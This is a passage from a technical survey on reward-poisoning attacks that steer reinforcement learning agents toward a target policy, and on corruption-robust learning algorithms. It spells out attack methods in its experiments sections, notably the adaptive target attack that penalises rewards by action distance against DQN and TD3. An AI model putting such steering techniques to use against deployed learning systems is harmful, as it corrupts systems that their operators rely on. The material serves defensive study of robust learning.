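CTRL produces different features every time it runs. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues reran it on each task, with early stopping and hand-tuned settings, until they had 100 representations that the program classified as attackable and 100 that it classified as robust. These labels apply to the features, so the same robot with the same backward-running goal appears in both groups.

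This agrees with the theory, in which shared features determine what a learner can infer from uncorrupted rewards. But someone who wants to protect a robot would also need to know which label a fully trained representation usually gets, and they can't learn that from two groups of equal size. Representations become more alike as CTRL converges, so early stopping may have created some of the variety.

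The label is sensitive to the features because the program requires target actions to keep their true rewards. If the features of the target actions span all d dimensions at every step, only the true weights satisfy this requirement. The attacker then cannot change any weights, and the margin can be positive only if the target policy already looks best. In the river with four separate features, a policy uses at most two of them at a step, so the attacker can change the weights of the others.

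In a continuous task, the target policy can pass through infinitely many states, but a numerical solver must use a finite sample. If the sample at some step contains fewer than d states, the attacker appears to have some freedom at that step, even if the full set of states would leave none. The label can therefore depend on the sample as well as on the features.

### How often the labels matched the outcomes

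For each of the 200 representations per task, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues ran up to 20,000 episodes of the attack that uses full knowledge of the linear model. They then checked whether the attacker's costs tapered off and whether the learner showed the target behaviour. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the outcome matched the label.

| Task | Attackable: costs | Attackable: behaviour | Robust: costs | Robust: behaviour |
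|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 100% | 98% | 100% | 93% |
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The learner's behaviour contradicted the label for 7 of the 400 representations labelled attackable and 35 of the 400 labelled robust. The latter errors are more dangerous for a defender, because the attacker imposed the target behaviour despite the robust label.

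The cost test fits a straight line to the first 500 cumulative costs and extends it to the end of the run. It counts the costs as sublinear if they lie below the line on balance. Passing the test suggests that cost growth slowed, but doesn't establish how the costs grow in the long run. For example, an attack that costs 1 per episode for 500 episodes and 0.9 per episode from then on passes the test, with a total of 18,050 against a predicted 20,000, although its cumulative cost still grows linearly.

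The test can also reject a successful attack. Suppose the attack cost is 0.1 per episode for the first 500 episodes, 0.5 per episode until episode 5,000, and zero afterwards. The total stops at 2,300, but the line reaches only 2,000 by episode 20,000, so the test classifies the cost as not sublinear. The test also can't distinguish growth of order √K from growth of order K^(3/4).

The behaviour test uses a different signature for each task:

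- The cheetah's average speed is negative.
- The car's average position is to the left of its starting point.
- The pendulum's average angle is within 5 degrees of 90.
- The FrozenLake agent doesn't reach the gift.

These criteria are easier to satisfy than the definition of attackability. A cheetah that shuffles slowly backwards passes, and a pendulum that spends half its time upright and half hanging down could pass too, since its angle might average 90 degrees. In FrozenLake, an agent that has learned nothing also passes, so the 98% for attackable representations is weak evidence of control. The 93% for robust representations is more informative because those agents reached the gift despite the attack.

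In the robust half of the experiment, the attack's failure may also be weak evidence that a different attack would have failed. The attacker takes the false rewards from the program's solution. If they do this even when the best margin is negative, the target policy isn't the best policy under those rewards, so a competent learner should reject it.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also implemented a simplified version of their two-stage black-box attack. Stage 1 applies light penalties for 5,000 steps instead of certifying a margin. The attacker then estimates the environment, solves the program and replaces the reward whenever the learner's action differs from the target policy's. This version doesn't use the Stage 2 certificate that fails in theory, so a successful run wouldn't confirm the K^(3/4) theorem.

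### Distance between network weights

In separate runs, with 20 trials per label, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues plotted how far the victim's policy was from the target policy. They put all the weights of each policy network into one vector and measured the distance between the two vectors. With attackable features the distance fell quickly towards zero, and with robust features it stayed large and volatile.

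If the distance between the weights of two networks with the same architecture is zero, their policies are identical, but a large distance is only weak evidence that their policies differ. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the weight vector without changing any action. Networks that start from different random weights also usually end up far apart, even if they behave alike.

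LSVI-UCB, as Jin and colleagues define it, has no policy network, since it picks the action with the highest optimistic Q-value. Its curves must therefore describe a network that the implementation adds. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues assume that policies with similar weights behave similarly, and they chose weight distance because comparing the policies' action distributions would take more computation. They also tested behaviour directly by measuring agreement rates, partly because the weight distance was so volatile.

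### Noise near the boundary

Anyone who applies the program to a real system has to estimate its inputs. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested the effect of estimation errors without running a learner or an attack. They sorted artificial linear MDPs, each with 20 states, 5 actions, 10 features and 10 steps per episode, into three groups of 100 by the best margin ε*. They then added Gaussian noise to the reward weights and checked whether the program still gave the same label.

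| Noise (standard deviation) | ε* above 0.1 | ε* between −0.1 and 0.1 | ε* below −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 100% | 94% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 73% | 99% |
| 0.2 | 98% | 60% | 100% |

At the highest noise level, labels for environments near the boundary are only slightly more accurate than random guessing. Margins this small may not be unusual, since the black-box theorem assumes margins of order 1/S, which is 0.05 for 20 states if we ignore constants.

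Noise in the transition probabilities never changed the label. This is plausible because the program limits only the length of the false weights, so an attacker can often offset a better next state with a lower immediate reward.

Even low levels of noise in the features often changed the label. The requirement to preserve the target's rewards may explain this too. Under that requirement, an attacker can change other rewards only when the target actions' features span fewer than ten dimensions. If the target policy visits ten or more states at a step, random noise almost always makes those features span all ten. CTRL's features are noisy estimates, which may be why the same task so easily receives both labels.

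### Attacks on deep learners

The baseline in these experiments comes from Xu and Singh (2025), in *Universal Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their "adaptive target attack" needs no knowledge of the environment or the learner. The attacker subtracts

Δ × (distance between the learner's action and the target action)

from each reward. The distance ranges from 0 to 1. When there are finitely many actions, it is 0 for the target action and 1 for every other.

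The analysis of total corruption resembles the argument that uses regret to bound departures, but it relies on an assumption instead of a regret guarantee. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − p, the learner's average distance from the best action under the reported rewards is at most δ. If the target policy is best under those rewards, the expected total corruption over T steps is at most (δ + p)TΔ. This bound is small if the learner rarely experiments, but it grows more slowly than T only if δ + p shrinks as T increases.

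In an earlier version, *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Singh (2023) tested the attack on MountainCar for 240,000 steps and Half-Cheetah for 600,000 steps, repeating each test 10 times. The victims were a deep Q-network (double dueling DQN) and TD3, a learner for continuous actions. The target policies ranged from random to expert. When Δ was large enough, the victims' actions stayed close to every type of target policy. When Δ was very small, the attack had almost no effect, presumably because the target was no longer the best policy.

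They compared the attack with a "greedy" one that also adds Δ to the reward of every target action. For Δ = 3 on MountainCar, the greedy attack changes the rewards by a total of 3 × 240,000 = 720,000. If the learner chose non-target actions 5% of the time, the adaptive attack would change them by a total of 36,000. When both attackers had the same limit on the total change, the adaptive one steered the learner better. The greedy attacker reaches the limit early, and the learner then sees true rewards for the target actions that are lower than the false ones it saw before. After the adaptive attacker reaches the limit, the learner seldom tries the actions whose rewards were false, so it corrects its mistake slowly.

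Neither victim uses an optimistic bonus. TD3 explores by adding random noise to its actions, so the total corruption keeps growing. With a customary noise level of 0.1 in each of the cheetah's six joints, the average distance from the target is still about 0.05 after the learner has adopted the target policy. At Δ = 50, the attacker alters the rewards by about 2.4 per step, or 1.4 million over the run. An optimistic learner whose bonuses shrink would let the attacker stop altering rewards, as UCRL did in the chain.

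MountainCar and Half-Cheetah are also tasks for which Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues found robust features. The two results are compatible because deep networks learn their own features during training, and Xu and Singh allow large penalties. In the standard version of MountainCar, every step earns −1, so a penalty of 3 produces a reward of −4, which the environment never gives. An attacker restricted to genuine reward values couldn't lower the reward.

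Other attacks on deep learners aim to cause damage rather than impose a particular policy. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) corrupted rewards in a small fraction of steps, which caused several standard algorithms, including DQN and soft actor-critic, to learn poor policies. In *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026), a study of wireless networks, the attacker reverses or shrinks the reward whenever the learner's estimated value exceeds a threshold. An optimistic learner's estimates are high from the start, so this attack could begin before the learner has made any progress.

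*When Critics Disagree* (2026) describes an attack on soft actor-critic, also in wireless control. The attacker uses disagreement between the learner's value estimates to decide which steps are eligible, then subtracts a bounded amount from the reward at those steps with a fixed probability. Timing also matters for optimistic learners. In the two-action example with 18 false reports, the first lowers the estimate for the better action by 0.2, and the eighteenth by only about 0.02.

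## Learners whose regret degrades slowly with corruption

A learner given a bound C on the corruption can stay optimistic by widening its confidence radius by C, but its regret bound then contains a term of order C√K. This term makes the bound uninformative once C reaches √K, which is about the amount of corruption a fully informed attacker needs. Learners that also change how they weight their data can reduce the term to order C.

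### What a wider radius can't repair

Let uᵢ = √(φᵢᵀG⁻¹φᵢ) be the uncertainty of observation i. Part of the C√K comes from replacing every uᵢ with its largest possible value. But the squares uᵢ² add up to at most d, so by Cauchy–Schwarz, corruption shifts the reward estimate by at most Σ |cᵢ| uᵢ ≤ √(d Σ cᵢ²) in the ellipsoid's units. This gives regret of order d√(K Σ cᵢ²), which is d times the root-mean-square total of Wei and colleagues. If every |cᵢ| is at most 1, this bound is at most d√(CK).

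Wei and colleagues show that the remaining factor of √K actually occurs, using an example for OFUL, the optimistic linear bandit algorithm of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues. The reward is the feature times a single unknown weight, whose true value is 1. In the early rounds the learner chooses between the features 1 and −1, and the attacker flips the sign of every reward. The attacker then stops, and the learner chooses between two much smaller features, ε and −ε.

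Suppose the first 100 of 10,000 rounds are false, with ε = 0.1, λ = 1 and no noise. Each false report changes the reward by 2, so C = 200. After those 100 rounds, the estimated weight is −0.99. The two actions always have equal bonuses, whatever the radius, so the learner follows the sign of its estimate and picks −0.1. Each true reward offsets only 0.1² = 0.01 of the 100 units of false evidence. Offsetting all of it would take 10,000 true rounds, and only 9,900 remain. The learner's regret is about 200 in the false rounds and 1,980 in the true ones.

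With n false rounds and ε = √(n/K), the same calculation gives regret of about 2√(nK). The false observations dominate the least-squares fit because they have large features, while the later true observations have small ones.

### Weighting observations by their uncertainty

He and colleagues repair this in their algorithm for corrupted bandits, CW-OFUL, which gives each observation the weight

w = min{1, α/u},

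where u is the uncertainty of its features when it arrives and α is a threshold. The learner minimises the weighted sum of squared errors, and G becomes λI + Σ wᵢφᵢφᵢᵀ. An observation in a poorly covered direction gets a low weight, because a false report would do the most damage there. The bonus still encourages the learner to try such actions.

The weights depend only on the features. The learner makes no attempt to detect false reports, and a true report with the same features gets the same weight. The scheme works because it limits how far any single report can move the estimate:

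1. A change of cᵢ moves the estimate by at most |cᵢ| wᵢuᵢ ≤ α|cᵢ|. Later data can only reduce this, because uᵢ shrinks as G grows.
2. All the changes together move it by at most αC, so a radius of βᵣ + αC keeps the true weights in the ellipsoid.
3. With α = βᵣ/C, the radius is 2βᵣ. Corruption only doubles it, whatever C is.

Low weights slow down learning, so the sum of the bonuses needs a new bound. The proof splits the rounds into two groups. In rounds with weight 1, the elliptical potential lemma applies as before, and the uncertainties sum to about √(dK). In the other rounds w = α/u, so u = wu²/α. The lemma also applies to the rescaled features √w φ, so the terms wu² sum to about d, and the uncertainties sum to about d/α. Multiplying both sums by the radius, with βᵣ of order √d, gives

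regret ≲ βᵣ√(dK) + βᵣd/α = d√K + dC.

In the example with the flipped signs, α = 1/200 and the 100 false reports have a total weight of about 0.56. True reports with small features get low weights too, but after about 830 of them the estimate becomes positive. The total regret is about 370, compared with 2,180 without weights.

The same method works in the earlier example, where the two actions are worth 0.8 and 0.6, and 18 false reports with a total corruption of 7.2 caused a regret of 1,996 in 10,000 rounds. The radius is 2 and α = 1/7.2. The first trial of each action has a weight of 0.14, the eighteenth has a weight of about 0.3, and trials from about the ninetieth on have full weight. The learner tries the worse action about 115 times, so its regret is about 23, with or without the attack. Widening the radius alone gave a regret of 165.

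The learner keeps some protection when C exceeds 7.2. If the attacker always reports 0 for the better action, the learner abandons that action for good after 35 trials, at a total corruption of 28. The ordinary learner did so after only two such reports, at a total corruption of 1.6.

When the best action is better than the others by at least a fixed gap, He and colleagues prove a regret bound of d²/gap + dC, up to logarithms. Their analysis also covers rewards that differ from a linear model by at most ε in every round. We can treat this error as corruption with C = Kε, which gives regret of d√K + dKε. Algorithms designed for approximately linear rewards reduce the second term to √d Kε. It is an open question whether one algorithm can be optimal for both approximately linear and corrupted rewards.

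The experiments are less striking than the theory. He et al. ran 10,000 rounds with d = 5 and 20 random actions per round, and reversed the expected reward in up to the first 450 rounds. CW-OFUL did slightly better than OFUL and a greedy learner, and the regret of all three grew linearly with the number of corrupted rounds. The attack doesn't depend on what the learner does, and the random actions continue to have large features in every direction, so the test doesn't include the situation in which OFUL fails badly.

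### Why some regret must be linear in C

No learner can guarantee regret below the order of dC against an attacker who sees its actions, even if the learner knows C. He and colleagues quote this lower bound from a 2021 paper by Bogunovic and colleagues.

Suppose there are d actions with separate features. One of them, chosen at random, is the good action and has reward 1, and the others have reward 0. The attacker reports 0 whenever the learner picks the good action, until the changes add up to C. Until then every report is 0, so the learner has no information about which action is good. In the first dC/2 rounds, the learner can pick at most half of the actions C or more times. With probability at least 1/2, the good action isn't among them. In that case the learner picks it fewer than C times, and the regret is at least dC/2 − C. For d = 10 and C = 100, this is a regret of at least 400 in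 the first 500 rounds.

The ordinary lower bound of order d√K holds without any corruption. CW-OFUL is therefore optimal up to logarithms when the learner knows C.

### From one step to many

*Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) extends uncertainty weighting to episodes with many steps and to nonlinear function classes. Its algorithm CR-LSVI-UCB adds the weights to the regression of LSVI-UCB. Because rewards and transitions share that regression, the weights protect against corruption of either.

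A nonlinear class has no matrix G, so Ye and colleagues define uncertainty by comparing functions in the confidence set with the fitted one. The uncertainty of a new input is the largest ratio, over all functions in the set, of the difference from the fitted function on that input to the differences on past inputs.

The sum of the bonuses is harder to bound for a general function class. In the linear case, √w φ is a shorter feature vector, so the elliptical potential lemma applies unchanged. A general function class may not contain rescaled copies of its functions. Ye and colleagues therefore group observations with similar uncertainty. Weights within a group have the same order of magnitude and nearly cancel, so the ordinary eluder dimension bounds the sum for each group.

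Let M be the largest total change at any single step h, summed over episodes. M is at most C, and C is at most HM. Ye and colleagues scale rewards so that an episode's total is at most 1. With rewards of up to 1 per step, their regret bound for linear MDPs becomes

d^(3/2) H² √K + dHM, up to logarithms.

The first term matches the LSVI-UCB bound without corruption, including the extra √d for recomputing old targets.

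To compute efficiently, the learner must be able to solve the weighted regression and must have a class of bonus functions simple enough for the proof to cover all the resulting value functions. The bonus that follows directly from the definition of uncertainty can depend on the entire data set, so Ye and colleagues assume a simpler class that approximates it and give conditions under which such a class exists.

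### Separate regressions for rewards and transitions

When the attacker can falsify only rewards, protecting the transition estimates is unnecessary. In 2025, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Logarithmic Regret for Linear Markov Decision Processes with Adversarial Corruptions*, introduced DW-LSVI-UCB, which separates the two problems. The "DW" stands for "double-weighted". The algorithm fits two regressions at every step:

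- The reward regression weights observations by their uncertainty, as CW-OFUL does, with α of order √d/M.
- The transition regression predicts which state comes next and weights observations by the inverse of an estimated variance, as UCRL-VTR⁺ does.

The optimistic Q-value is the sum of the estimated reward, the predicted next value and a bonus for each. This makes the algorithm model-based, unlike LSVI-UCB. Zhao and colleagues use separate regressions for the reward and the next value because combining them in a single target makes it hard to control corruption and use the variances at the same time.

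Like LSVI-UCB, DW-LSVI-UCB applies its latest value function to old transitions. To limit how much this weakens the regret bound, the proof splits the prediction error into one part for the optimal value function, which is fixed, and another for the difference between the estimated and optimal values. The learner also recomputes its values only when the determinant of one of its matrices has doubled, which limits how complicated the value functions can become.

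The regret bound assumes a positive minimum gap. Its proof counts mistakes in bands, as He, Zhou and Gu do for uncorrupted rewards. The number of episodes with a mistake of at least ε at a given step is at most about

d²H³ log²K/ε² + dHM/ε.

Multiplying by ε and summing over the bands and the H steps, as in the uncorrupted case, gives

regret ≲ d²H⁴ log²K/gap + dH²M + lower-order terms.

Corruption adds to the logarithmic regret instead of multiplying it. Without corruption, the leading term improves on the earlier LSVI-UCB bound of d³H⁵ log K/gap by a factor of dH/log K.

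The lower-order terms grow slowly with K but are very large. Two of them, d^7.5 H⁶ log K and d⁴H⁹, together exceed 4 × 10¹³ for d = H = 10. Rewards in this paper lie between −1 and 1, so a learner can lose at most 20 per episode, or 2 × 10¹³ in a trillion episodes. The theorem therefore describes how regret eventually grows, but its bound is too large to be useful for a run of realistic length.

The same separation suits UCRL-VTR with estimated rewards, and it is simpler there because false rewards leave the transition confidence set valid. The learner can keep its transition regression and put uncertainty weights on the reward regression only. Suppose it fits one reward regression for each step and knows M. Each regression then receives one observation per episode, as in a bandit, and its bonuses contribute d√K + dM. Adding the transition bonuses for weights that are the same at every step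 gives

regret ≲ d√(H³K) + dHM.

This bound follows from combining the proofs of Ayoub and colleagues and of He and colleagues, and it appears in neither paper. If the learner knows a separate limit for each step, the last term improves to dC. For M up to about √(HK), the regret has the same order as without an attack.

Ye, He and colleagues introduced CR-OMLE in *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) for the opposite case, in which the learner knows the rewards and the attacker corrupts the transitions. It fits a transition model by maximum likelihood, with uncertainty weights based on how much plausible models disagree about the next-state distribution. Its regret is of order √K + C. Like UCRL-VTR, it is optimistic and model-based, but it protects the transition model, which false rewards don't damage directly.

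### Guessing the corruption level

The learner is unlikely to know C. The simplest response is to choose a budget C̄ and run the algorithm as if C = C̄. CW-OFUL then has regret of order d√K + dC̄ if C̄ ≥ C, and possibly linear regret if C̄ < C. Setting C̄ = √K makes both terms d√K, so the budget does not change the rate. Ye and colleagues use the same approach for MDPs, as do Zhao and colleagues.

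A larger budget increases the regret bound even when nobody attacks. Against an attacker who sees the actions, He and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid this. If a learner's regret without corruption is at most R in every environment, some attack with total corruption of order R/d gives it linear regret. The proof compares two environments, each with d actions:

1. In the first environment, one action pays 1/4 and the others pay 1/8. Each wrong choice adds 1/8 to the regret, so the learner makes at most 8R wrong choices on average.
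2. Some wrong action therefore receives at most 8R/(d − 1) trials on average, and fewer than 16R/(d − 1) with probability at least 1/2.
3. In the second environment, that action pays 3/8, which makes it the best. The attacker reports 1/8 whenever the learner tries it.
4. The learner sees the same data as in the first environment, so it behaves the same way. The attacker's changes total at most about 4R/(d − 1), and the learner loses at least 1/8 in almost every round.

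For d = 10, K = 1,000,000 rounds and R = d√K = 10,000, a total corruption of about 4,400 is enough to make the learner's regret exceed 120,000 with probability at least 1/2.

A learner that tolerates corruption of order K^(3/4) must incur regret of order dK^(3/4) in some environment without an attack. This is another form of the argument from regret to departures.

Learners that randomise can, however, adapt to an unknown C if the attacker has to commit before seeing the action and C counts the largest change over all actions. This is because the attacker in the second environment doesn't know when the learner will try the best action and so must falsify its reward in every round, which makes the corruption level K/4. Two approaches adapt to an unknown C in MDPs.

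### Elimination and its limits

The earliest corruption-robust bandit learners use action elimination. The learner keeps an upper and a lower bound on each action's value, discards an action when its upper bound falls below another action's lower bound, and chooses uniformly at random among the rest. Unlike an optimistic learner, it keeps trying every action it hasn't ruled out, so a few corrupted rewards early on are less likely to make it overlook a good action.

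With many steps, random choices rarely reach distant rewards. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* proves this using a combination lock without corruption, a chain of H states in which one action moves the learner forward and every other action sends it to a dead end. Only the correct action in the last state earns a reward. Until the learner has opened the lock once, it can't rule out any action, because the lock looks identical to an environment with no rewards. Random choices open it with probability A^−H, where A is the number of actions. The expected regret is at least K/8 for any K up to A^H/4. With two actions and 20 steps, this bound holds for up to 262,144 episodes.

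The algorithm in that paper, SuperVIsed.C, combines elimination with optimism. It runs about log T copies of an optimistic learner in layers. Layer ℓ keeps data from a random sample of at most a fraction 2^−ℓ of the episodes. If the attacker corrupts 100 episodes, layer 7's data will include fewer than one of them on average, so a small extra bonus keeps its bounds valid. Each layer rules out actions and passes the rest to the layer below, which has more data but is more vulnerable to corruption. Each layer picks the remaining action with the highest upper bound, so it explores a combination lock as an optimistic learner would.

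The lower layers may visit states that the more robust layers never reach on their own. The algorithm therefore sometimes switches to a more robust layer mid-episode, so that this layer can learn about those states.

SuperVIsed.C needs no knowledge of C. But the layer that resists the corruption runs in only about one episode in C, so the others can repeat a mistake many times before it corrects them. For linear MDPs the regret is of order

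C√((d³ + dA)T) + C²√(dT), times powers of H.

Here C counts corrupted episodes. The bound becomes uninformative once C exceeds about T^(1/4), or 100 episodes when T is 100 million.

### Choosing between guesses

Wei and colleagues' method, COBE, works when C is unknown. It takes any learner that needs to know C and runs copies of it, each with a guess for C twice as large as the previous copy's. In each episode it picks one copy at random, and each copy is half as likely to be picked as the one before it.

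With a million episodes, the guesses might be 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and so on, with probabilities of about 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each copy is affected only by the corruption in its own episodes. If a copy's guess is exactly right, that corruption is about 512 whatever the guess, so a high guess requires no more caution than a low one. The guesses start near √K because smaller ones wouldn't improve the rate.

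COBE then compares the copies' total rewards, each divided by the probability of picking that copy. If a copy with a low guess does much worse than one with a higher guess, the low guess must have been wrong, so COBE drops that copy and restarts the rest. Because the reported rewards may be false, the test includes a margin for the corruption each copy may have seen. COBE's regret has the same order as the underlying learner's when C is known, apart from logarithmic factors and a small additive term.

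COBE's guarantee is therefore only as good as the learner it runs. In linear MDPs, Wei and colleagues used two:

- An efficient variant of LSVI-UCB gives √K plus the root-mean-square corruption, which is at most of order √((1 + C)K).
- A variant of an algorithm called VARLin gives √K + C, but it is computationally inefficient, and its bound contains d^4.5 √K and d⁴C.

They left open whether an efficient algorithm could achieve √K + C. Uncertainty weighting largely settles this question. Ye and colleagues run COBE with CR-LSVI-UCB and get regret of order d^(3/2)√K + dC, ignoring powers of H. The combined algorithm is efficient whenever CR-LSVI-UCB is.

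For finite MDPs, Wei and colleagues also achieve regret of min{1/gap, √K} + C, ignoring other factors, without knowing C. The gap is the difference in value between the best and second-best policies, and the best policy must be unique. Their method first picks a candidate, which is the policy run most often by the copy with the lowest guess of C. It then tests the candidate against a learner that may use any other policy, and returns to the first phase with a higher guess if the candidate doesn't keep its lead.

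### The guarantees side by side

The table leaves out powers of H, constants and logarithms. "Sees actions" means the attacker can choose each change after seeing the learner's action, and "commits first" means they can't. C^r is the root-mean-square total, and A is the number of actions.

| Method | Attacker | Knows C? | Regret | Efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFUL with a wider radius (bandits) | sees actions | yes | d√K + C√(dK) | yes |
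| CW-OFUL (bandits) | sees actions | yes | d√K + dC | yes |
| CR-LSVI-UCB | sees actions | yes | d^(3/2)√K + dM | if the regression and bonus are |
| DW-LSVI-UCB, false rewards only | sees actions | yes | d²/gap + dM + d^7.5 | yes |
| SuperVIsed.C | commits first | no | C√((d³ + dA)K) + C²√(dK) | yes |
| COBE with LSVI-UCB | commits first | no | d^(3/2)√K + dC^r | yes |
| COBE with VARLin | commits first | no | d^4.5 √K + d⁴C | no |
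| COBE with CR-LSVI-UCB | commits first | no | d^(3/2)√K + dC | if the regression and bonus are |

The rows measure corruption differently. A targeted attack can have a small C in the first four rows and a C proportional to K in the others. The river attack, for example, had a corruption level of 48, 800 or 1,000 depending on the definition. For reward poisoning, the guarantees in the first four rows are more relevant, even though they require a budget chosen in advance.

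### Against an attacker who steers

A fully informed attacker needs total corruption of order √K to steer an ordinary learner with regret of order √K. For an attacker who doesn't know the environment, the claimed bound on total corruption is K^(3/4). At these two levels of corruption, the three kinds of regret bound grow at very different rates.

| Regret bound | C = √K | C = K^(3/4) |
|---|---|---|
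| √K + C√K | K | K^(5/4) |
| √K + √(CK) | K^(3/4) | K^(7/8) |
| √K + C | √K | K^(3/4) |

The first bound is uninformative in both cases, since regret can't grow faster than K. Under the additive bound, corruption of order √K doesn't change the rate. With corruption of order K^(3/4), the average loss still goes to zero, though slowly. In a bandit with d = 10 and a million rounds, d√K + dC is 20,000 for C = √K, or 0.02 per round. For C = K^(3/4), it is about 326,000, or 0.33 per round, which is about a third of the largest possible reward.

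An attacker who knows that the learner is robust can increase the corruption. A learner with budget C̄ still has no regret asymptotically as long as C̄ grows more slowly than K, so the attacker can still steer it in an attackable environment. In a bandit, using regret to bound how often the learner departs from the target shows that the attacker needs at most about (d√K + dC̄)/ε corruption, where ε is the target's margin under the false rewards. The robustness guarantee implies that an attack usually needs more than C̄. A larger budget therefore increases the corruption needed to steer the learner but doesn't make an attackable environment robust.

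## Value-targeted regression when rewards are chosen by an adversary every episode

In an adversarial MDP, each episode k has its own true reward function rᵏ, whereas corruption-tolerant learners assume a single true reward function whose observed values may be corrupted. The adversary chooses rᵏ before the episode and may take all earlier episodes into account. The transition probabilities are fixed but unknown to the learner. In the full-information version, the learner sees all of rᵏ after the episode, including the rewards for actions it didn't take.

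Write Vₖ(π) for the value of policy π from the initial state under the rewards of episode k. If the learner uses policy πₖ in episode k, its regret is

Σ Vₖ(π\*) − Σ Vₖ(πₖ), summing over episodes,

where π\* is the single policy with the highest total in hindsight.

### Alternating rewards

Suppose there are only two policies, A and B. In the first episode, A earns 0.5 and B earns 0. After that, B earns 1 and A earns 0 in one episode, then the reverse in the next, and so on. Over 1,000 episodes, A earns 499.5 and B earns 500.

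A greedy learner follows the policy with the higher total so far. It picks A in episode 2, when only B earns anything. B then leads 1 to 0.5, so the learner picks B in episode 3, when only A earns anything. This pattern continues, so the learner earns nothing after the first episode, and its regret is about 500. A learner that uses only the latest rewards makes the same choices.

Optimism doesn't help, because the learner sees both policies' rewards every episode and has nothing left to explore. Every deterministic learner, including UCRL-VTR, fails on some sequence of rewards, because the adversary can predict the learner's next choice and give that policy a reward of 0 and the other a reward of 1. Over K episodes, the learner earns nothing, while the better of the two policies earns at least K/2.

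The remedy is to randomise and to change the probabilities slowly. Suppose the learner picks each policy with probability proportional to exp(α × that policy's total reward so far), with α = 0.037. In this example, neither policy's probability ever exceeds 0.505, and the learner earns about 495 on average, so its regret is about 5.

Low regret doesn't mean high reward, since a learner that knew the pattern would earn at least 999. *Near-Optimal Dynamic Regret for Adversarial Linear Mixture MDPs* (2024) uses a stricter standard, in which the comparison policy may change between episodes. Its regret bound is d√(H³K) + √(HK(H + P)), where P measures how much the comparison policy changes. If the comparison policy switches every episode, P grows in proportion to K and the bound is uninformative.

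### One episode of OPPO

*Provably Efficient Exploration in Policy Optimization* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2019) combined gradual updates with value-targeted regression for linear mixture MDPs. Its algorithm, OPPO, is an optimistic variant of proximal policy optimization, a standard method in deep reinforcement learning. OPPO starts with a policy that picks actions uniformly at random. Episode k then goes as follows.

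1. In every state and at every step, the learner multiplies the probability of each action a by exp(α Qᵏ⁻¹(s, a)) and rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one.
2. It follows the new policy πᵏ for one episode and sees the reward function rᵏ.
3. It estimates the mixture weights θ̂ by value-targeted regression on the transitions from earlier episodes.
4. Working backwards from the last step, it evaluates the policy it has just used:

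Qᵏₕ(s, a) = rᵏₕ(s, a) + x · θ̂ + β √(xᵀΛ⁻¹x), clipped to lie between 0 and the number of steps left,

Vᵏₕ(s) = Σ πᵏₕ(a | s) Qᵏₕ(s, a), summing over actions a.

OPPO uses the same regression and bonus as UCRL-VTR. But UCRL-VTR takes the action with the highest Q and uses that maximum as the state's value, while OPPO uses the average Q under its current policy. Step 1 is a form of mirror descent. The new policy maximises the expected Q minus a penalty for differing from the old policy. The penalty is 1/α times the new policy's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old one, so a small α keeps the two policies close.

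This example uses the two-bank river with α = 0.5 and ignores the bonuses and any error in θ̂. Under the uniform policy the swimmer rests half the time, so at step 2 the near bank is worth 0.1 and the far bank 0.5. At step 1, resting is worth 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 and swimming is worth 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34. The update raises the probability of swimming at step 1 only from 0.5 to 0.505, but it raises the probability of resting on the far bank at step 2 to 0.62. In the next episode, if the rewards stay the same, swimming at step 1 is therefore worth 0.11 more than resting, up from 0.04. Cai and colleagues use a much smaller α in their theorem, about 0.019 for 1,000 episodes of this length.

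The learner computes Vᵏ after episode k and later uses it as the regression target for that episode's transitions. The errors still average to zero because Vᵏ depends only on rᵏ, πᵏ and transitions from earlier episodes, all of which were fixed before episode k began. If Vᵏ also depended on the transitions of episode k, the errors might not average to zero.

This argument would fail if an adversary could choose rᵏ after watching the episode. The adversary could always give a high reward to the place where the swimmer had landed, which would bias the transition model. UCRL-VTR with estimated rewards avoids this because it fixes the values it uses for an episode before the episode starts.

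### Where the regret comes from

In UCRL-VTR's proof, the learner's values are never below the optimal values. OPPO's values are only upper bounds on the value of its current policy, so comparing it with the best fixed policy requires a different argument. Cai and colleagues split the regret into three parts.

The first part comes from updating gradually. In any single state, the mirror descent steps do almost as well as the best fixed choice for the whole sequence of Q-estimates. The transitions never change, so the best fixed policy visits each state equally often in every episode, and the bounds for separate states add up to at most

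αH³K/2 + H log A / α,

where A is the number of actions. A large α makes the first term large, because the learner commits too much to the latest rewards. A small α makes the second term large, because the learner takes too long to leave the uniform policy. The best choice gives H²√(2K log A).

The second part comes from random actions and transitions. It averages to zero and is of order √(H³K). The third part comes from errors in the predicted next values. Optimism ensures that errors along the best policy's path can't add to the regret, and each error along the learner's path is at most twice the bonus. The elliptical potential lemma bounds the sum of the learner's errors by d√(H⁴K), up to logarithmic factors.

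The total regret is of order d√(H⁴K), provided log A is at most of order d². UCRL-VTR has the same bound for fixed rewards when the weights vary by step. Gradual updates don't worsen the dependence on K, because a learner that doesn't know the transitions can't avoid regret of order √K even with fixed rewards. If the rewards were fixed and the learner knew the transitions, greedy updates would be better, since they would find the best policy within H episodes and lose at most H² in total.

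The proof needs fixed transitions for reasons beyond the regression. Wei and colleagues cite work showing that no learner can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than K if an adversary can also choose new transitions every episode.

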